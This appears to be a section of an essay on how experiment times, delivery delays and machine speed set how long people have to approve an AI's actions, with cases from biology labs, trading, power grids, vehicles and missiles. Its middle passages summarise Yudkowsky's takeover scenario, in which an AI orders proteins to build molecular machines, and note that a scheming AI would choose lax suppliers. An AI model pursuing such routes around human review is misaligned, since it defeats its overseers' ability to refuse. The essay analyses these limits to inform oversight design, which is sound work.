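The durations in the table add up when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a laboratory wants a strain of bacteria to produce more of an enzyme. It has to choose a version of the gene, a stretch of DNA to control it, a temperature and a mixture of nutrients. Each choice has ten options, testing an option takes five days, and the best option at each stage depends on the earlier choices.

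The laboratory can test ten options for the gene, keep the winner, test ten options for the control DNA, and so on for four rounds, which takes 40 cultures and 20 days. An AI that analyses each round instantly does not shorten the 20 days, and neither do more copies of it.

The laboratory can finish sooner by using more cultures. Testing every combination at once takes 5 days but needs 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 cultures. Testing the choices in pairs takes 10 days and needs two rounds of 100 cultures. Each further choice multiplies the number of cultures needed to test everything at once by ten, so ten choices would need ten billion cultures, against 100 if tested in sequence.

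Kelly underrates how much intelligence helps here. If the AI knows enough biology to rule out seven of the ten options at every stage, testing all the remaining combinations takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cultures. The laboratory can then finish in one round, which cuts the project from 20 days to 5. Even better judgement could not shorten it further.

Extra resources cannot shorten some sequences of steps. A researcher who wants mice with a particular combination of altered genes may have to breed two generations, one after the other. Pregnancy lasts about three weeks and the pups take at least six weeks to mature, so each generation takes around ten weeks. The second generation cannot start until the first has grown up, however many mice the laboratory keeps.

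In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this property "serial causal depth", the number of events that have to happen one after another. He notes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to get new generations of chips twice as fast, though it could have afforded to. He infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to build on earlier ones. Yudkowsky has long warned that AI might improve itself very quickly and is not an ally of Kelly's, so his agreement on this point carries some weight.

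The same reasoning explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. These forecasts look inconsistent, because the first would be ten times as much progress at a similar or slightly higher average speed. Amodei's reason is that any number of projects can run side by side, but experiments and hardware need a certain number of rounds, each with an unavoidable delay. Those rounds would fit into ten years but not into one.

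The time between steps determines how often the AI needs approval. In the 20-day project, the AI needs approval on days 0, 5, 10 and 15, whether it thinks at human speed or a million times faster.

### A model that waited for a laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated biology laboratories, reported an experiment of this kind in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots handle the liquids, and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein by *cell-free protein synthesis*, which uses the machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the robots made and measured them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the companies reported that the cost fell by 40%.

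After GPT-5 gained access to a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, it took three rounds and about two months to beat the lowest previous cost, or roughly three weeks a round. Reactions of this sort run for hours, and a model designs a batch in minutes or hours, so most of the three weeks must have gone to people preparing ingredients, robots filling and reading plates, and staff sorting out problems. A day of review in each round would have added about 5% to the total time.

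A reviewer could not have approved the mixtures one at a time, since there were about 6,000 in a round, and would realistically have had to approve them in batches. Before each design ran, software checked that the robots could physically carry it out. This is a simple form of pre-authorisation, but it did not test whether a design was wise. The mixtures were harmless and the project concerned a single protein, so it gives little idea of how review would work with dangerous materials.

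The three weeks could also shrink. If Ginkgo removed the pauses for people and supplies, a round could come closer to the length of the reaction, and a one-day review might then double it. Automation can reduce delays from shipping, scheduling and office hours, which account for much of the world's present slowness, but it can do much less about delays from chemistry.

### Why small machines move faster

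A machine's natural speed depends on its size. Sandberg's point that large motors are generally slower than small ones follows from simple mechanics. Eric Drexler worked out the consequences in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book about building machines out of individual molecules.

Take two robot arms with the same shape and material, one ten times as long as the other. The force an arm can bear without breaking grows with its cross-section, so the long arm can take 100 times the force. Its mass grows with its volume, so it weighs 1,000 times as much. Acceleration is force divided by mass, which gives the long arm a tenth of the acceleration of the short one. It also has ten times as far to go to swing through its own length. The time to cover a distance from rest is proportional to the square root of distance divided by acceleration, so the long arm needs √(10 ÷ 0.1) = 10 times as long:

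*shortest time for a movement ∝ length of the machine*

If a one-metre arm takes half a second to complete an operation, a ten-metre arm takes five seconds and a one-millimetre arm takes half a millisecond. Drexler calculated that an arm around a ten-thousandth of a millimetre long could perform about a million operations a second.

The economist Robin Hanson applied the rule to minds in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a hypothetical economy of *ems*, software copies of human brains that can run at different speeds. Hanson expects faster ems to use proportionally smaller bodies, so that they don't spend their time waiting for their limbs to respond. An em at 16 times human speed would suit a body about 11 centimetres tall, and one at 1,000 times would suit a body under 2 millimetres. Bostrom's mind at 10,000 times human speed, in a full-sized body, would experience a half-second reach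 as about 83 minutes.

Half a second is still far too short for anyone to approve the reach. Large machines are slow enough for people to approve a job, such as digging a trench in a particular place, but not each movement within it. Small machines are faster still, but one small machine can usually do only a little. Yudkowsky worries about small machines that can build more of themselves, since a large number of them could do the work of a large machine without its delays.

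### Faster, fewer or more experiments

*Think Twice* lists several ways to speed up research: running each experiment faster, getting more from each one, running many at once and choosing the most useful ones. These have similar effects on a project's total time but quite different effects on the time a reviewer gets.

An AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If each experiment takes five days and they have to run in sequence, the project falls from 5,000 days to 50, a gain to which Kelly's essay gives too little weight. But the AI still waits five days between requests for approval, so the reviewer has as much time for each request as before, and far fewer to read.

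Running experiments at the same time does not shorten the wait either. The reply describes a machine that carried out 1,536 chemical tests in one cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. Each test still needs its full reaction time, though the number of decisions may rise.

Shrinking the apparatus can shorten the wait. The reply suggests that instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, an AI could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber. A fall of 56 metres takes about 3.4 seconds, and a fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes about 1.4 thousandths of a second. This works for gravity because the physics is the same at both sizes. But a cell is already small, and a smaller dish does not make it divide sooner. The reply proposes building networks of chemicals that imitate a cell's processes and run faster, though somebody would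 have to check that they behaved like the cell.

Simulation removes the physical experiment altogether. Kelly answers that people still have to test a simulation against the real thing, which takes as long as the real thing does. A reader of his essay objected that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already use "digital twins", detailed computer models of physical systems, and that experimenting on such a model is thinking. The reader is right about subjects such as ordinary bridges, which engineers can design by calculation because they have known the relevant laws for a long time. But nobody has a comparable model of a human body, so Kelly is right about drug trials, where a simulation can suggest which drug to test but cannot replace the test.

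A simulated experiment harms no one, so it seldom needs approval. Simulation tends to leave fewer physical steps, but each one rests on a lot of work that the reviewer has not seen, and the reviewer has to judge whether the simulation is as reliable as the AI assumes.

### Yudkowsky's fast mind and its tools

Yudkowsky's objection is more serious, because he expects a fast mind to treat slow tools as a problem to solve. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that combines small abilities into larger ones, as a hacker combines minor flaws in a computer system to take control of it. The AI would aim for "rapid infrastructure", meaning tools that act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. In his example, which is much like the story Kelly mocked, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins from laboratories and uses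 them to build molecular machines, all within about a week.

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky grants that robots and sensors improve more slowly than computers, so fast-thinking researchers would soon be waiting for equipment. But he argues that until now there has been little reason to build faster equipment, because slow human brains held research back anyway. He points out that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the limit, laboratories would run around the clock, as particle accelerators and large telescopes do.

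When a biology laboratory closes at night, its cells keep growing in the incubator, so the closing shows only that people limit the hands-on part of its experiments. If a five-day experiment consists of one day of handling and four of growth, robots that do the handling ten times faster shorten it to 4.1 days.

Yudkowsky then concedes that new sensors and tools take a long time to build compared with rewriting a program, and that this delay might prevent an AI from improving explosively. He compares the delay to that of *delayed neutrons* in a nuclear reactor. When uranium atoms split, they release neutrons that split more atoms. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of the fragments. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, the reaction needed these late neutrons to grow at all, and it doubled every two minutes. If the neutrons released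 immediately had produced the same surplus on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

By the rule that a corrective action must take effect within about 1.44 doubling times, Fermi's team had almost three minutes to respond. With the faster doubling, they would have had about a seventh of a second. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred was late, but humans could control the reaction because it could not grow without those neutrons. A fast AI that cannot proceed without some slow step is likewise controllable at the pace of that step. This kind of control can disappear with little outward change. If the team had added enough uranium, the reaction would no longer have needed the late neutrons, and humans would have had no time to respond.

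Protein folding bears on whether an AI could pass that point. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that if an AI could predict protein structures purely by thinking, molecular machines would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the structures of most proteins with high accuracy, but such machines have not followed. This is evidence against his prediction but doesn't refute it, because AlphaFold does one narrow job and Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that could also design machines and plan how to build them. AlphaFold also partly supports Kelly's view, since it learned from structures that laboratories had spent some fifty years measuring.

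Yudkowsky also compares a fast AI to a whole civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, searching for the quickest way to get faster tools. He objects to picturing it as a spirit trapped in a statue. In a footnote he jokes that the AI might take over the world in four human days and complain of having waited 20,000 years of its own time for its proteins to arrive. Those figures imply a mind about 1.8 million times faster than ours. Even so, the laboratory's delivery time limited how fast the AI could act, and people had days to refuse the order at the stage when the AI most needed outside help.

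The extra days help only if someone examines the order during them and recognises its purpose. An order for proteins does not come labelled with its purpose, and an AI planning something harmful would choose a supplier that asked few questions.

### How long the limits last

Amodei shares some of Yudkowsky's expectations, but over a longer period. He thinks other factors heavily limit intelligence at first, but that over time it "increasingly routes around" them. An AI might develop laboratory tests to replace animal studies, build instruments to collect missing data, or help redesign clinical trials. The limits set by physical laws would remain, and the others would weaken but not disappear.

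Commenters on Amodei's essay thought he still overrated the obstacles. One did not see how anybody could be confident that there were no ways round them, when AI would do many times more intellectual work than civilisation has put into any topic. Another expected molecular machines, or failing that human-like robots, to run experiments at least ten times faster than people could under AI direction. Judging by the arithmetic of the five-day experiment, robots would probably fall well short of this wherever growth or healing takes most of the time. Molecular machines might do better, but the commenter gave no reason to expect them soon beyond assuming that physics allows them.

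Another commenter suggested that Amodei may have chosen a modest pace partly because he thinks societies can absorb only so much change at once. If so, some of his delays are ones he thinks people should want, and an impatient government or company might remove them.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn to do useful work, which is a separate question from how fast it acts. An agent that books travel has to learn from mistakes with real bookings. This takes time, and few customers want an agent to practise on their trips. The limit is tightest where errors are expensive, which in his view explains why AI research assistants worked better than shopping agents.

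Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied that an AI might learn most of what it needs from games, programming and simulated settings, where it can practise easily, and then need very little real-world experience. Companies could also train it on their own internal work. If they concentrated on speeding up AI research itself, outsiders might see few signs of progress until the system was already very capable. Narayanan agreed that this kind of transfer would be strong evidence against his view. He said he would change his mind if, for example, a company developed a skill like driving or drafting a legal complaint almost entirely in the laboratory, or if an agent did such work reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell.

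If Narayanan is right about learning, capable agents will arrive gradually, and people will have time to work out which actions need consent and to write the rules. But once an agent has learned a task, its copies can all perform it at once, leaving people little time to apply those rules.

Cotra also distinguishes the time AI needs to change every job, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms, from the time until the first serious harm, which depends on the least cautious person. Someone who wants to spread a disease will not wait for a regulator. Narayanan prefers to counter that danger by controlling other things the attacker needs, such as by screening orders for biological materials and checking customers' identities. This puts the human check at the point where the attacker, like Yudkowsky's imagined AI, has to wait for somebody else.

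### Approving the step that nobody can undo

In the enzyme project, a reviewer can spend the five days of the first round reading about the options for the second. The exact plan for the second round depends on the first round's result, so the AI can submit a conditional plan, such as "if one of these three versions wins, test the following ten controls". The reviewer approves the branches in advance, and only a surprising result needs a new decision.

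Some experiments can even start before the review is complete. If the cultures are harmless and disposable, a flaw found on the second day wastes only two days of incubator space. The reviewer then has a veto over a running experiment rather than the power to consent before it starts, which is enough control when the bacteria are harmless.

Slow results do not protect people from an injection or the release of an engineered organism, because these steps take seconds and nobody can reverse them. The delay can make matters worse, since evidence of harm takes as long to arrive as evidence of benefit. If a drug causes cancer after ten years, its reviewers can spend that decade studying the next drug without any warning about the first. People therefore need to finish the review before such a step begins, using whatever they learned while earlier, safer steps were running.

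Moderna made millions of doses of its COVID-19 vaccine before it knew whether the vaccine worked, partly at the US government's expense. If the trial had failed, the company would have thrown the doses away, which would have wasted money but harmed nobody. The doses could not go to the public until the FDA consented, but because manufacturing had overlapped with the trial, deliveries began within days of the decision.

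In chipmaking, a mistake wastes only time and money. Once a factory has started on an advanced design, a serious error may waste the whole 14 to 20 weeks of production. If production typically takes 17 weeks, a one-week review beforehand saves time on average when it has better than a one-in-17 chance of catching such an error.

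## Markets, power grids, vehicles and missiles that move faster than a person

Managers at a chip factory have weeks to check a design. In other settings, conditions change before anyone can read a request for approval, and in several of them this was true decades before capable AI existed.

Most people need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and a second or more to brake for an obstacle in the road. Understanding an unfamiliar problem can take them from several seconds to an hour or more. A person cannot respond to an event that ends within a quarter of a second. If the event lasts a minute, they may have time to stop a machine but not to find out what is wrong with it.

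### Price crashes that end in under a second

In the 1990s, stock exchanges began replacing their trading floors with computers that match buyers and sellers. Sandberg notes that delays in automated trading fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. He cites a claim that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which would explain why firms keep paying for speed that no human trader can match.

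*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, revised for journal publication in 2013), by the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues, reports 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices from 2006 to 2011 that were too quick for people to follow. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times before rising, and lose at least 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern upwards. Five or six years contain about 1,250 to 1,500 trading days, so the rate was between 12 and 15 a day across all the shares studied, not almost one a day as *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) states.

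Johnson and colleagues found that the market's behavior changed abruptly for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. They interpret this as a switch from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, so a trader watching the screen could not have recognized such a crash before it was over.

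Researchers disagree about the cause. In Sandberg's summary of the theory of Johnson and colleagues, the trouble begins when there are more trading programs than strategies and too little time to process information, so many programs do the same thing at once. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares such events in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, mentions human traders as another possible cause. One person's order can be so large that it uses up every offer near the current price, and the price then jumps in milliseconds although nobody reacted quickly. A colleague could review such an order before the trader sends it, but there is no single order to review if programs reacting to one another cause the crash. Under either explanation, nobody can step in once the price has started to move.

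*To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows one such episode, which took place within the half-second ending at 14:39:02 on an otherwise ordinary day. The exchanges reported their trades to the system-wide feed after varying delays, so trades from different moments appeared on it together. A supervisor watching the feed would have learned of the trades late and in the wrong order. A person could have helped only before 14:39:01.5, by limiting what the programs could do. Regulators introduced limits of this kind, in the form of automatic trading pauses, after the larger flash crash of 2010.

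### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, had far more time than that on 1 August 2012 and still lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, described that morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July the firm installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. The code reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg, a feature Knight abandoned in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never tested Power Peg again. On any server that still had the old code, the setting would now turn on Power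 Peg, which would keep sending orders after the customer's order was full.

| Time | What happened | What a person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician misses one of the eight servers when installing the new code | Check all eight |
| 1 August, 8:01 | Knight's system sends the first of 97 e-mails that report an error in SMARS | Read them and postpone the launch |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without stopping | Disconnect SMARS |
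| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spreads the fault to them | Disconnect SMARS |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders | |

The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, which was too fast for anyone to approve them one at a time. But senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened, and 45 minutes is plenty of time to disconnect a program. If the losses built up evenly, stopping at 9:35 would have limited them to around $50 million.

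Staff looked for the fault while the program was still trading. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen lagged behind the trading and did not display the firm's limits. Staff removed the newest code, which is a sensible first guess when a program fails after an update, but this made things worse. Stopping SMARS would have required much less understanding than repairing it, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

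Knight also had a reason to hesitate. It handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, SMARS alone handled over 1%, and disconnecting SMARS would have let down customers. A person who must weigh that harm to customers against a fault nobody understands will probably take longer than a few minutes, unless the firm has decided beforehand when to disconnect.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm held $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. At that pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

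Human review would have worked best in the days before the launch. The SEC concluded that a second technician could have prevented the event by checking the installation, and the firm could have waited a day for that check. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC's announcement (2013) describes as its first under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

### How fast a power grid falls

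The generators on a European power grid turn in step, so that the current alternates 50 times a second, or at 50 hertz. When a power station fails, customers go on drawing the same power, and the generators that remain supply the difference from the energy of their own rotation. They slow down, and the frequency falls. Engineers call the resistance of these heavy machines to a change of speed *inertia*. At the first moment:

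*fall in frequency per second = 50 × missing power ÷ (2 × energy stored in rotation)*

If a grid's machines store 100 gigawatt-seconds of energy, the output of 100 large power stations for one second, a loss of 2 gigawatts of supply makes the frequency start to fall by 0.5 hertz a second. In continental Europe, the normal frequency is 50 hertz and automatic equipment begins cutting off customers at 49, so this grid would reach that point in about two seconds if nothing else responded. With half the stored energy, it would take about one second. ENTSO-E's *System dynamic and operational challenges* (2020), from the European association of grid operators, warns that a quicker fall leaves less time for the actions that restore the balance between supply and demand.

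Grid size also matters. ENTSO-E's *TYNDP 2020 Insight Report Inertia* explains that losing one power station barely changes the frequency of a large grid, but changes that of a small grid quickly and by a lot. If a large grid breaks apart into several small ones, its operators have less time to respond when they most need it.

The grid's protections act in stages, fastest first. Relays disconnect a short-circuited line in around a tenth of a second. Controllers at power stations detect the falling frequency and raise output within seconds, and in continental Europe this reserve must be fully active within 30 seconds. A second automatic reserve takes over within about five minutes. Operators in control rooms order further changes over the following ten minutes or so. Automatic equipment therefore handles the fall in frequency, using settings that people chose long before, and operators manage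 the recovery.

When the continental European power grid split in two on 8 January 2021, the response went roughly as planned. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*, the split occurred at 14:05 after a chain of equipment failures. Automatic and manual measures followed, and the automatic ones held the frequency long enough for operators to rejoin the two parts about an hour later, at 15:08, without major loss of supply.

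### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first to begin with voltage that was too high. The clock times in the table come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, and from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025).

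| Time | What happened | What acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth | Operators, who cut exports to France and reconnect lines |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage is within limits and the swings have stopped, but small wind and solar plants start to drop out | Nothing |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 megawatts | Automatic protection against high voltage |
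| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 megawatts | Unknown |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 megawatts | Partly high-voltage protection, partly unknown |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Automatic disconnection of customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Automatic protection |
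| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | Automatic protection |

The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the loss of the Granada transformer, and the longest pause between two large losses was 19 seconds. The frequency then fell fast, reaching 48 hertz by 12:33:21 according to an estimate ENTSO-E (2025) gave soon after the event. Spanish voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). The official scale for grid incidents counts high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not qualify as a voltage violation.

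Each disconnection helped cause the next. Reactive power sustains the electric and magnetic fields in grid equipment but delivers no energy, and too much of it raises the voltage. Many of the plants had been absorbing it, so when one disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, the voltage rose for the others.

The operators' remedy was shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings had pushed the voltage down. They switched the reactors by hand and, according to ENTSO-E's briefing, could not connect the unused ones in time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that the investigators recommend automatic switching. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, also found that automatic switching of such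 equipment was not widespread in Spain and that this slowed the response.

In the half hour before the collapse, the operators' measures stopped the swings but also raised the voltage. Connecting more reactors between 12:22 and 12:32 might have helped, but the voltage looked normal, so nothing prompted the operators to do it. In the formula for the approval window, detection took up nearly all the time.

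The automatic plans for disconnecting customers worked as intended but did not save the grid, because engineers had designed them for a shortage of power. The voltage was already too high, and cutting off customers tends to raise it further by lightening the load on the lines. Some plants had also set their protection to trip at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, so the automatic equipment, which each owner had set up separately, helped bring down the grid. Rules that people approve in advance can fail together when nobody has checked how they interact.

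*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the investigators' finding that even much higher inertia, which slows a fall in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the European grid. Only the people who wrote the voltage rules and checked the plants' settings had time to prevent the blackout, since they could have acted in the years before it.

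### Airbags and warning systems

An airbag has to be full before the driver reaches the steering wheel. An old industry rule of thumb allows an unbelted driver to move about 12.5 centimetres towards the wheel before then. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour hits a wall and stops evenly in 0.15 seconds. The driver keeps moving while the car slows, and covers the 12.5 centimetres in about 52 milliseconds. The bag takes about 30 milliseconds to fill, which leaves about 22 to detect the crash and fire the bag.

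That matches Sandberg's figure of 15 to 30 milliseconds for the decision. He adds that dedicated electronics could already make it in the early 1970s, and that faster computers have only made it more sophisticated. A driver needs roughly fifty times as long to press the brake. Engineers make the human choice in advance, when they set the force at which the bag fires, and they can spend years on crash tests to get it right.

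Sandberg's other example is Japan's earthquake warning system, which stops trains before the shaking reaches them. Damaging earthquake waves travel at 3 or 4 kilometres a second and radio signals at nearly the speed of light, so a train 100 kilometres away might have 20 seconds once the sensors have recognised the earthquake. A high-speed train braking in an emergency slows by roughly 3 kilometres an hour each second. If a controller took ten seconds to approve the stop, the train would be going about 30 kilometres an hour faster when the shaking arrived. A false alarm only delays passengers, so braking without human approval is easy to justify.

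### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Cars that drive themselves on motorways give the driver more time, because the car can keep driving while it waits for a response. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed without the driver's attention. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a request for the driver to take over. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds, and normally may not begin stopping the car until at least ten seconds after the request.

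In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 kilometres an hour, the original limit for such systems, and 361 metres at 130, the limit since 2023. The driver has those ten seconds only if the car can drive itself safely over that distance, so a more capable system gives the driver more time.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. If the driver doesn't respond, the regulation requires the car to stop. Stopping is safer than driving on, though a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous.

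If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves by itself, and the regulation does not require it to wait for the driver. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, the car would reach the child in 1.2 seconds, and it needs more than 20 metres to stop.

### The F-16's last-second recovery

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose track of their height or black out in a tight turn. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. A computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares it with a terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

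The pilot's deadline comes well before impact. An F-16 that is 3,000 metres above flat ground and diving at 45 degrees at 300 metres a second would hit the ground in about 14 seconds. Pulling out of the dive at that force takes about 650 metres of height, so the recovery has to begin within 11 seconds, or sooner if the aircraft must first roll upright. In the last three seconds, neither the pilot nor the computer can prevent the crash.

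The designers made the system wait until the last second or two, rather than act early with a wide margin, because pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose and would switch off a system that kept taking over. The pilot can act until then and can also override the recovery. Starting so late leaves little room for an error in the map or in the estimated weight of the aircraft.

In 2016 the Air Force released video of a student pilot who had blacked out in a turn over Arizona. As the aircraft dived, his instructor radioed him more than once to recover. The aircraft's automatic system pulled it out of the dive before the student had fully regained consciousness. He would have died if the system had needed his consent, and the instructor, who had seen the danger, could not move the controls. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

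### Missiles and the minutes left for a decision

Sandberg gives the flight time of a missile between Moscow and Washington as about 30 minutes, and between Islamabad and Delhi as 5. Simple mechanics supports both figures. The most economical path between Moscow and Washington, about 7,800 kilometres apart, takes a little under 28 minutes after the engines cut out, and the engines burn for a few minutes before that. For short distances, ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth:

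*flight time = √(2 × distance × tan(launch angle) ÷ g)*

Islamabad and Delhi are about 690 kilometres apart. A missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least energy, takes a little over 6 minutes to cover that distance, and one launched on a flatter path, at 33 degrees, takes 5. Missiles based closer to the border would take less time.

Only part of a missile's flight time is available for a decision. For an attack on the United States, satellites detect the heat of the launch within a minute or so, radars may need another ten minutes to confirm it, and land-based missiles need perhaps five minutes to receive an order and get clear. That leaves about 14 minutes of a 30-minute flight, and reaching and briefing the president takes some of those. Published estimates of the president's time to decide usually range from about 6 to 12 minutes. If the flight lasted only 5 minutes,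 detection would take one minute and confirmation two, and launching a missile in reply would use up the remaining two.

A longer missile flight leaves time to check one instrument against another. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated the launch of first one and then four more American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported it as such. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it, and the radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, detected none. With a 5-minute flight, the missiles would have landed before a similar check could finish.

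On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said it detected the missile at 6:43 in the evening and that it came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. Two days later India said the launch was an accident during maintenance. Nobody could have determined the missile's purpose in those seven minutes, but Pakistan didn't need to, because it could still have retaliated afterwards.

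A missile's flight time is a deadline for retaliation only if the attack would destroy the weapons or leaders needed to retaliate. A country that keeps missiles on submarines at sea can wait to confirm whether there was an explosion and take hours to decide. But an incoming missile has to be shot down before it lands, so some navies let their last-ditch guns fire automatically.

Sandberg notes that faster machines also put pressure on drone pilots. The pilot becomes the slowest part of the system, but judging whether an attack is right still takes time, and the pilot takes the blame both for being slow and for being wrong.

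### The cases in order of speed

The table is ordered from the shortest deadline to the longest. The times for people are rough and apply to someone who is awake and watching.

| Case | Time the world allows | Time a person needs | What acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | 15–30 milliseconds | About 1 second to brake | Crash sensor |
| Ultrafast price crash | Under 650 milliseconds | About 650 milliseconds just to notice | Trading programs |
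| Loss of 2 gigawatts on the small example grid | About 2 seconds before customers lose power | Minutes | Power station controllers and relays |
| Lane-keeping handover | At least 10 seconds | 2–26 seconds | Driver, or the car if the driver is late |
| F-16 dive from 3,000 metres | About 11 seconds | A few seconds, if conscious | Pilot, then computer |
| Iberian cascade | 27 seconds | Minutes to connect a reactor | Automatic protection |
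| Missile, Islamabad–Delhi | 5 minutes | Longer than that to confirm and consult | Nobody in time, unless the reply can wait |
| Missile, Moscow–Washington | 30 minutes, of which perhaps 6–12 for the decision | About as long as that | Head of government |
| Knight Capital | No fixed deadline, but about $10 million lost per minute | Seconds to disconnect, over 45 minutes to find the fault | Staff, after 45 minutes |

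Physical deadlines depend on things the AI's speed cannot change, such as how fast a missile flies, how long a driver takes to reach the steering wheel and how much height a falling aircraft needs to pull up. But market deadlines can get shorter, because other programs set them and those programs can become faster.

An AI can change how much time people have left before a deadline. If a program had found Knight's fault by 9:31, the staff would have had a correct diagnosis to approve while most of the money was still safe. Leaving more time for a person would not help with an airbag, because a driver could not react within even the full 52 milliseconds.

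## Software, AI research and network attacks: where the environment is itself a computer

When an AI works on other software, its environment can respond almost as fast as it thinks. A compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, finds a typing error within seconds, and a small test takes about as long. Waiting for a person to approve the next step is then often the slowest part of the work, as with the one-minute software test. A computer network may contain other AIs, which can shorten the deadline.

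Even so, plenty of work on computers takes days or months because it needs a vast number of calculations or people's cooperation.

### Testing and releasing software

Programmers usually run a set of automatic tests on every change before they add it to a product. Martin Fowler's essay *Continuous Integration*, which many software teams follow, endorses a limit of about ten minutes for these tests. Teams can run the tests faster by spreading them over more machines. Ten hours of tests take six minutes on 100 machines, as long as no single test takes longer than that.

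The table lists other steps between writing a change and having it in general use. The figures for iPhone apps come from Apple, and the others reflect common practice.

| Step | Typical time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a small change | Seconds | The computer |
| Tests on each change | About 10 minutes | The computer, and how many machines the team pays for |
| Sending a new version to a company's own web servers | Minutes to an hour | The computer |
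| Endurance test for faults that build up slowly | 1–3 days | The length of use that the test imitates |
| Apple's review of an iPhone app | Under 24 hours for 90% of submissions | Apple's reviewers |
| Apple's gradual release of an update | 7 days | A fixed schedule, so that faults appear while few users have the update |
| Trial of two versions on real users | 1–2 weeks | Users, who behave differently at weekends |
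| Prototype circuit board for the software to control | 1–3 weeks | A factory |

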